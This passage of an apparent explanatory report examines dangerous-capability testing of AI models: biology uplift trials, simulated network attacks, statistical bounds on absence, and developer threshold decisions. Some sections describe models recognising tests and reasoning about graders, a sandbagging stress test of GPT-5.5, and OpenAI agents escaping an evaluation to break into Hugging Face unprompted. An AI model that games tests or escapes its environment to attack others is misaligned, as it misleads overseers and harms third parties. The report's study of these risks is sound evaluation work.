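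Models' guesses about what the test measured had a similar association with success. According to Infobae, models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time. This makes sense, because a model that suspects an attacker planted a warning would see ignoring it as correct. The line that peralice added to the prompt also revealed what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when just announcing a test did not.

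These results concern typical performance, since the models were able to respect the warnings and often didn't. They don't directly show how much evaluation awareness changes scores on ability tests, but they suggest how an ability test could go wrong without any deception. A model that mistakes a hacking challenge for a test of restraint might stop early, and the evaluator would record a lack of skill.

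Some evidence suggests that models also think about the evaluator during capability evaluations. OpenAI studied "metagaming" (reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen) and found that it increased over some training for o3 and later models. The increase appeared in capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and games. The trend may be continuing, since the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

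A biased test can still rank models correctly. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI noted that models that did better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between two versions of a model, but a capability threshold depends on the level of ability, and the bias would shift the measured level.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* finds that models rarely identify replayed conversations as tests, at about the same rate as real conversations. The method is less reliable for agents. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. The method would also be hard to use for hazardous abilities, since ordinary use contains few complete attacks to replay.

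A more direct check is to change the consequences of a high score for the model and see whether its score changes. OpenAI reports that Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with GPT-5.5. Apollo made it appear to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered every question correctly on two sets and scored 99.6% on a third task. However, in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspicion that this was an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. A model that recognises a test for sandbagging can pass simply by answering correctly, so the result is weaker evidence about how GPT-5.5 would behave in a test whose purpose it hadn't recognised.

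## Comparing test scores with real-world assistance and attacks

An employer can check an aptitude test by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. Psychometricians call this performance the *criterion*, and a test has criterion validity to the degree that its scores predict the criterion. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the criterion is real-world harm. But evaluators can't ask anyone to build a weapon or attack a hospital, and the worst outcomes are too rare to compare with test scores.

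A survey suggests how rare huge disease outbreaks caused by people are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about biological risk, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median estimate of the chance of such an outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, was 0.3%. If AI doubled a yearly risk of that size, the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years would rise from about 3% to about 6%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the models were safe.

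Safeguards make the comparison even harder. If developers protect their highest-scoring models best, those models may cause less harm than weaker ones, even if the test measures ability perfectly. Employers have a similar problem when they check whether a hiring test predicts job performance, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done.

Evaluators therefore use substitutes for the criterion:

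| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Whether people do better on a safe task with a model than without | Real attackers and the harmful task itself |
| Simulated network | Whether an AI agent can complete a whole attack | Defenders who respond |
| Recorded misuse | What attackers tried to do with AI | What they could have done without it, and attackers nobody caught |
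| Real incident | That an attack is possible outside a test | How often similar systems had the chance and did nothing |

Google DeepMind's researchers analysed records of 12,000 attempts to misuse AI. The records show which steps attackers wanted help with, but without a comparison group, they can't show how much difference the help made.

### Answering questions about virology

The comparison is most direct in biology, because researchers have tested both models' knowledge of laboratory work and what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. The best-known test of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. Its questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the test-taker must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random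 guessing on a list of five would succeed one time in 32.

*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the test, while the latest models it covers scored 55–61%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and help, so 22% probably understates what experts can do at work.

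The score also depends on which questions a developer uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of 279 questions because they require images. Judging cell health by eye is part of laboratory work, so a text-only score omits a skill that matters for the criterion. The report describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

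A model's knowledge helps a novice only if the novice can get it out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested this with 57 people and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

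The overall figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of correct answers, since the largest gain on any single benchmark was about fourfold. If so, a novice who would get 30% of answers right without a model would get about 64% right with one, roughly twice as many.

Novices with models scored 28% on the VCT, but this figure is imprecise because it comes from the ten participants who did the multiple-choice tasks. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full performance even before any laboratory work.

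### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing this kind of work by hand. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

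For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

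| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but people with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

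Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest reduction, no effect and a more than twofold increase. They estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

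Experts had generally overestimated both what novices can do and how much the models would help them. Before they knew the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents gave median forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists among them were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

### What the trial could and couldn't detect

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the much lower rates they found, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as the trial had.

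Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold increase, since it would almost certainly have detected a rise from 6.6% to 33%. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, well below a fivefold increase.

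They also want researchers to run an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within limits chosen in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The trial's data would support the claim that AI less than tripled the completion rate, but not that AI less than doubled it.

Even that claim covers only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. The models are also old. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and several generations of models have followed it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

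### Wrong advice and missing hand skill

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. One explanation is that the tasks required *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would make little difference.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, suggests a simpler obstacle. The researchers read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on DNA assembly, the one task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

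Poor manual skill may explain fewer of the AI group's failures than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 people in the group had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, a rate of 21%. But the models had often given bad advice, and many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Their notebooks show that only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

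If all 60 people who requested any materials had received good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of the actual 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Participants would still have had to complete the other core tasks.

The reanalysis found that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. This is good evidence that their advice has improved, but it doesn't establish how much more a novice would achieve. Rodriguez and colleagues leave that question to future trials.

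Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, think people exaggerate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* distinguishes basic techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But only five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials provided, so learning each basic skill may be much easier than getting them all to work.

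Machines could also do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* includes one test in a real laboratory, in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA successfully. One demonstration can't establish how reliable this is, but it gives some reason to doubt that manual skill will always be a bottleneck.

### Designing an uplift trial

Vaccaro and colleagues set out a general design for measuring uplift. Their main measure is the ratio

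U = performance with AI / performance without AI

where people in both conditions have the ordinary tools that a real user would have, such as a search engine. A third condition has the AI do the task alone. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time, the AI alone 50% and people with the AI 30%. (These figures are invented.) U is 1.5, which might suggest a weak model, but the third condition shows that people are using a strong model badly. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern on their computer tasks.

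The earlier evidence is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, with ratios from 0.94 for teams planning biological attacks to 2.5 for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. The number of participants is missing for four of them, and data were released for only one.

They prefer a ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare studies that score performance differently. Such comparisons are risky because a plan that scores 40 points on a marking scheme isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 20. The ratio also doesn't show the starting level. If a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% and biology students' from 30% to 45%, U is 3 for the novices and 1.5 for the students. Yet in groups of 100, the model would help four more novices and 15 more students succeed.

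When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small trial, a lack of successes could easily be due to chance. If none of 76 people succeed, the true success rate could still be almost 4%.

Voudouris and colleagues object that uplift trials measure the people as much as the model. METR, which contributed to the laboratory trial, accepts that the result reflects both what the models could do and how well participants used them. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although images can help with troubleshooting. But participants who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone may not have helped.

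For some decisions, it is right to measure a person and an AI model together. If the threat model concerns novices, their difficulty in using AI is part of what limits the risk. But the result may not hold for other people, or for the same people after a year of practice. A trial of novices can't test the suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

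Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying the conditions most likely to matter, such as training in how to use the model, extra software and computing budget. This would show how much the result depends on the participants' skill, but each variation needs more people. With 440 participants per group, a trial with four versions of AI assistance and one control group would need 2,200.

Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of some leading biology benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide. This works best for hosted models, since a developer can tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected.

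Vaccaro and colleagues propose using regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. A successful prediction would provide the evidence of criterion validity that evaluators lack. But the regression needs several trials that use the same design with different models. Laboratory biology has only one large trial, and its participants could switch freely between models.

Their method for checking proxy tasks would also need uplift results on many pairs of tasks. In their worked example, a proxy counts as valid if uplift on it and uplift on its target task have a correlation of only 0.25 or more. A proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target has an 88% chance of being valid, and under the same assumed numbers, a task with no similarity would have a 68% chance. These numbers illustrate the method and aren't suitable for approving a proxy.

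### Attacking a simulated network

For cyberattacks, evaluators have mostly tested AI agents working alone. Evidence on how much AI helps human attackers is limited. The only cyber trial on Vaccaro and colleagues' list, a Meta study with 62 volunteers, found no significant effect.

UK AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", is closer to a real attack than a set of separate challenges, because an agent has to complete 32 steps in order. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. A later saved version of the model did so in six of ten. Kimi K3 later succeeded in one in ten attempts.

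Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. All three results still show that completing the path is possible, which could not be established by solving practice challenges, however many.

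The network also provides a crude check on shorter tests. Among the models CAISI compared, GLM-5.2 scored lowest on both capture-the-flag challenges and ExploitBench, and it completed much less of the network than the strongest American models. The shorter tests and the network therefore both show a large difference between these models. But this only compares one kind of test with another, and it would take many more models to learn how well a benchmark score predicts progress through a network.

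The network has no active defenders, and how much this matters depends on how often they would notice an attack. Suppose a model completes an undefended path 60% of the time, and defenders' chance of stopping it is the same at each of the 32 steps.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of completing the path |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Two models with the same score could also perform very differently against defenders. An agent that tries hundreds of noisy actions before finding one that works isn't penalized in an undefended simulation, but in a real network defenders might stop it after the first alarm. A slower, quieter agent could score lower in the simulation but be more dangerous in a real attack.

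The simulation can also make attacks look harder than they are. It has one target, whereas a criminal can try many companies, abandon those with good defences, and step in when an agent gets stuck. Results from an undefended network therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on real risk. Evaluators could learn more by running the same models on matched networks with and without defenders and checking whether the models rank in the same order on both.

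### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier test scores had given reasonable warning that leading models had the necessary skill. By April, a model from another developer had completed a long simulated attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 70% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges. The intrusion provided evidence that those tests couldn't, because nobody had designed Hugging Face's network to contain a route for an agent to find.

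The scores didn't predict that an attack would happen, because that depended on the agents' propensity to leave their assigned task and on weaknesses in the test environment, which capability scores don't measure. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, assumed in their conclusion about Kimi K3 that someone would direct the attack, but nobody had directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A security analyst who read the scores as forecasts of misuse by people would have been looking for human attackers rather than agents that attacked without being told to.

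A single incident is also weak evidence about how closely scores and attacks are related. Suppose developers ran 50 similar evaluations with high-scoring models and 50 with low-scoring ones, and the only break-in involved a high-scoring model. If scores made no difference, there would still have been a 50% chance of the break-in involving a high-scoring model.

The single case in July 2026 is enough to refute the claim that AI agents can't break into a real company without a person directing the attack. To learn how the risk changes with ability, developers would need to record every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, including failed attempts, and the number of runs in which no agent tried. Evaluators could then compare the rates for models with different scores.

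## From test results to thresholds and risk estimates

A developer has to make a release decision long before there are enough incidents to show whether a model's test scores predict harm. Suppose a model fails all 60 challenges in a test of exploit development, and the developer wants to release it without extra safeguards. Kane's approach to validity, which Freiesleben and Zezulka follow, breaks the argument for doing so into four inferences.

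| Inference | Conclusion | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model solved none of the 60 challenges | The grader rejected a working exploit, or the model refused to try |
| Generalization | It would rarely solve other challenges of this kind | Sixty challenges are too few, or too alike |
| Extrapolation | It would be of little use in a real attack | Attackers have better tools or another route |
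| Decision | It doesn't need extra safeguards | Even a small chance of severe harm may be too high |

The decision to add safeguards depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as well as on the evidence. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 20 times as much damage as needlessly restricting a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A developer who is 90% sure that a model is harmless should therefore still add them.

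A safety case works in the opposite direction. Its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough, breaks it into smaller claims and looks for evidence for each. Kane's argument about a single test would be one part of a safety case. Other parts might be arguments that the safeguards work or that thieves can't steal the weights, so a very capable model can still have a sound safety case.

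Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. These include claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Some claims are modest, such as that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but another claim is that such misalignment is very unlikely.

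Claims can back each other up in this way, whereas Kane's four inferences all have to hold. If each inference has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 66% chance. If pervasive misalignment has a 2% chance and mitigations would stop 60% of the resulting catastrophes, the remaining risk is at most 0.8%. (All these inputs are invented.) The second calculation fails if one mistake undermines both claims. For example, if a model recognizes tests, both its alignment and the mitigations could look better than they are. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

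According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases often rely on two premises about testing. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in tests. The second is that evaluators will see weaker precursor capabilities before dangerous ones appear.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds at a rate p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

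p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 failures the bound is 4.9%. The last column of the table shows why a low bound may not be low enough.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 300 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 26% |

Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts, all failing. By nearly the same calculation, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Evaluators can therefore give little reassurance about an attacker who will make more attempts than they did. For example, a model with a 1% success rate would have no successes in a 60-attempt test 55% of the time.

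*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats absence as something evaluators have to prove. The default hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and evaluators may call the capability absent only if the results would be improbable under that hypothesis. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

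A safe model can also fail a demanding test. If the threshold is a 1% success rate and the model's true rate is 0.1%, the model still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. An evaluator who allows one success needs 473 attempts to rule out a 1% rate, but the safe model then passes 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose testing sequentially. After every attempt, the evaluator compares how well a safe success rate and a dangerous one explain the results so far, and she stops once one explains them sufficiently better than the other. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, a test of fixed length needs 628 attempts. A sequential test can stop after 326 if they all fail, and each success adds about 254 more. If the model's true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes roughly 400 attempts on average,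 which fits the paper's finding that sequential testing saves up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Testing many capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing one. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten separate capabilities, ten tests with a 5% error rate will wrongly clear at least one of them 40% of the time. The paper's simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which raises the number of clean attempts needed to rule out a 1% rate from 299 to 528 for each capability. A developer who publishes a list of absent capabilities needs this correction, but one who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't, because a model with even one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it.

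### Related tasks and weak elicitation

Sixty failed attempts are often not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of six challenges, and it fails every time. If the model either always solves a given challenge or never does, the repeats add nothing. The evaluator has only six results, and the upper bound on the share of such challenges the model can solve is 39%, rather than the 4.9% that 60 independent failures would give. Refusals also raise the bound. If the model refused in half of 60 independent attempts, only 30 tested its skill, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

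Running more attempts can fix those problems but not weak elicitation, because the bound applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes testing models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That setting removes one cause of low scores, but a better harness could still raise the scores, so the result isn't a statistical upper bound.

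In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI placed the models below its highest level of cyber risk because, in testing, they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but failed to carry out complete attacks on their own. How reassuring these failures are depends on the number of independent attempts, the tools the models had, and the success rate that would have worried OpenAI.

### Detecting a crossing late

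Even good tests can miss the moment when models cross a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They put all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and assume that a system at level y_t fails every test of a danger above that level. Below it, tests detect danger at a rate r(y), which they call the test sensitivity. Evaluators take the most severe danger they have detected as their estimate, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance that they detect that a system has passed the threshold y* is

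1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y* to y_t. The chance is zero for a system exactly at the threshold and grows as the system moves past it.

Suppose, in invented units, that the capability of the leading systems rises by 1 a year and the sensitivity is 2 throughout. Evaluators who test the newest system six months after a system first crosses the threshold have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing. The chance is 86% after a year and 95% after 18 months. If they have no tests for the first half-unit above the threshold, the chance after a year falls to 63%.

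Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier, which keep the estimate accurate, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how far a system can get past a threshold before anyone notices. They also warn that competition between developers can leave testing underfunded or keep developers from acting on the results.

Bova and colleagues' model shows why the absence of a detection is weak evidence just after a system crosses a threshold, but it should not be used to estimate an actual delay in detection. Evaluators would need to know how sensitive their tests are, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. The model also leaves out false alarms, such as a success that came from cheating, because it assumes that systems never pass a test beyond their level.

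Developers have tried to allow for late detection with a "safety buffer", adding safeguards as soon as a precursor capability appears. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the buffer is reliable. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, and a model could cross it between two evaluations. Both capabilities may also appear at once, for instance because a better harness improves both. Thorough testing before release can still catch a sudden gain in skills that criminals might misuse, but it comes too late if the danger is a misaligned system that the developer is already using internally.

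### The evidence behind current determinations

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for several categories of capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a score. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

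On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It based this on its own evaluations and on expert assessments, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. In effect, OpenAI required evidence that the capability was absent, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend.

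By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, based on evidence described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the published vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In assessments led by experts, it also found and combined unknown flaws to take control of a computer through a hardened browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

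This is strong evidence of skill, but rating Astra "Critical" still took judgement. OpenAI published results for one browser and one operating system, while the condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts guided the work, although the condition rules out human intervention. Given the harm that could result from underestimating Astra, it was reasonable to treat it as Critical without waiting for proof on every point.

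On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, as quoted by thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser vulnerabilities, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

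OpenAI chose the Critical level despite those 15 failures, which were not strong enough statistical evidence to rule it out. Even if the challenges were independent, a model that solves 18% of such challenges would fail 15 in a row about 5% of the time.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-2 finding is based mostly on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The finding is a judgement based on failures that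 limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce experts, rather than on a score below a cut-off.

The finding for Opus 5.5 is therefore no stronger than the one for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that in one automated task on designing biological sequences, people had two to ten times as many resources as the model, which could have lowered the model's score. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organization to check its conclusion.

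Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it also places below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report in this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. thezvi accepts Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close Mythos 5.2 came to the threshold.

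One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI research, is numerical: whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own AI development. Anthropic found no such doubling for Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi disputes a similar finding by citing a METR estimate of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, for another internal model of roughly similar ability. That range falls on both sides of two, so a numerical threshold alone doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic would also need to decide whether to act only if the estimate exceeds two, or also whenever it can't be confident that the true figure is lower.

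Google faces a similar choice. Its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon can't rule out several thresholds, according to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Numerical risk models

A *risk threshold*, unlike a capability threshold, specifies an amount of expected harm. Bova and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues to set one above which the risk from a model would be intolerable. To compare a model with such a threshold, analysts estimate the expected harm by multiplying the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. The figures below are invented.

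| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 2% |
| Average loss per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $40 million |

A capability test is most informative about the third row, but half of the increase here comes from the second row, because AI makes each attempt cheaper. The ratio between the two totals is easier to defend than either total. If there were really 300 groups, both totals would triple, but AI would still quadruple the expected loss.

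Multiplying averages, as in the five-stage example, can underestimate the number of successful attacks when skilled attackers also make more attempts. Suppose ten of the 100 groups make 32 attempts each without AI and succeed 9.1% of the time, while the other 90 make two attempts each and succeed 0.1% of the time. The averages across groups are still five attempts and a 1% chance of success, which multiply out to five successful attacks a year across the 100 groups. But the expected number is about 29.

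To connect benchmark scores to these quantities, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, assigns a benchmark to each parameter that AI might change. Analysts can't calculate the parameter directly from the score, so SaferAI asks experts to estimate it, a method the nuclear power industry also uses. The experts consider five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task, and estimate the parameter for a model that can do that task. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again, and SaferAI combines the second estimates. Each expert also gives a confidence interval, using a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence.

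This takes a lot of work because a risk model with 20 such parameters needs 100 estimates from each expert in each round, so SaferAI spreads the rounds over a longer period. It had tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which used a workshop to connect scores on the cyber benchmark Cybench to probabilities in a risk model. SaferAI called this a preliminary demonstration, but suggested that others could use the results to make indicative estimates of future models' risk from their Cybench scores.

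The weakest part of this method is the experts' estimate of a real-world probability from a benchmark task, a numerical version of Kane's extrapolation inference. Discussion can correct the experts' misunderstandings and careless guesses, but it can't replace missing evidence about how much a model that solves a given Cybench task helps a criminal. Experts' forecasts for the laboratory trial with 153 novices were far too high, even though its outcomes were well defined. A mapping from Cybench also stops being useful once models solve all its tasks, because it then gives every stronger model the same risk estimate.

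Errors grow when analysts multiply estimates. If each of four estimates is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If the experts share a bias that doubles all four, the product is 16 times too high. Group discussion may make shared biases more likely. SaferAI could measure these biases by having the same experts predict upcoming test results, such as how far a new model gets through a simulated network, and comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

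Until someone does this, an absolute figure such as $40 million a year is too uncertain to compare with a risk threshold. The models are still useful for finding which assumption affects the result most. If doubling the number of attempts changes the result more than any plausible change in a test score, analysts should study attackers' costs before commissioning another benchmark.

### Fixed cut-offs and judgement

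The best argument for a fixed cut-off is that a developer can't quietly move it after seeing an inconvenient result. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find reasons why it falls short of a threshold. Outsiders can check whether a model scored above 50%, but not whether three experts were right to find its advice unconvincing. Fixed cut-offs also help prevent gradual increases in capability from going unnoticed. If each new model is 10% more capable than the last and the developer compares each only with its predecessor, capability nearly doubles over seven releases without any single step looking large.

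Cut-offs also go out of date. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model reached the ceiling of many of the company's concrete evaluations. Under the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic gives less weight to strict thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. Unlike a cut-off, an expert can take into account whether a model cheated, had already seen the answers, or is weak only in the skill an attacker could most easily supply. A developer with a fixed cut-off may also be tempted to keep its model's score below it by testing with a small computing budget.

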